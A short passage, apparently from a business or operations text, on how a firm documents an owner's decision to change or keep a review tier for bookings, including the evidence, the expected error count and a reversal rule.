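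An owner who raises a tier on good evidence will sometimes still see an expensive failure, because an upper bound of 0.1% on the error rate allows one error in every 1,000 bookings. Blame for that failure is hard to share, but the firm can protect the owner by recording the evidence, the expected number of errors and the reversal rule before the change takes effect. It should also record the owner's name on decisions to leave a tier unchanged, along with what the reviews cost that year and how many errors they caught.
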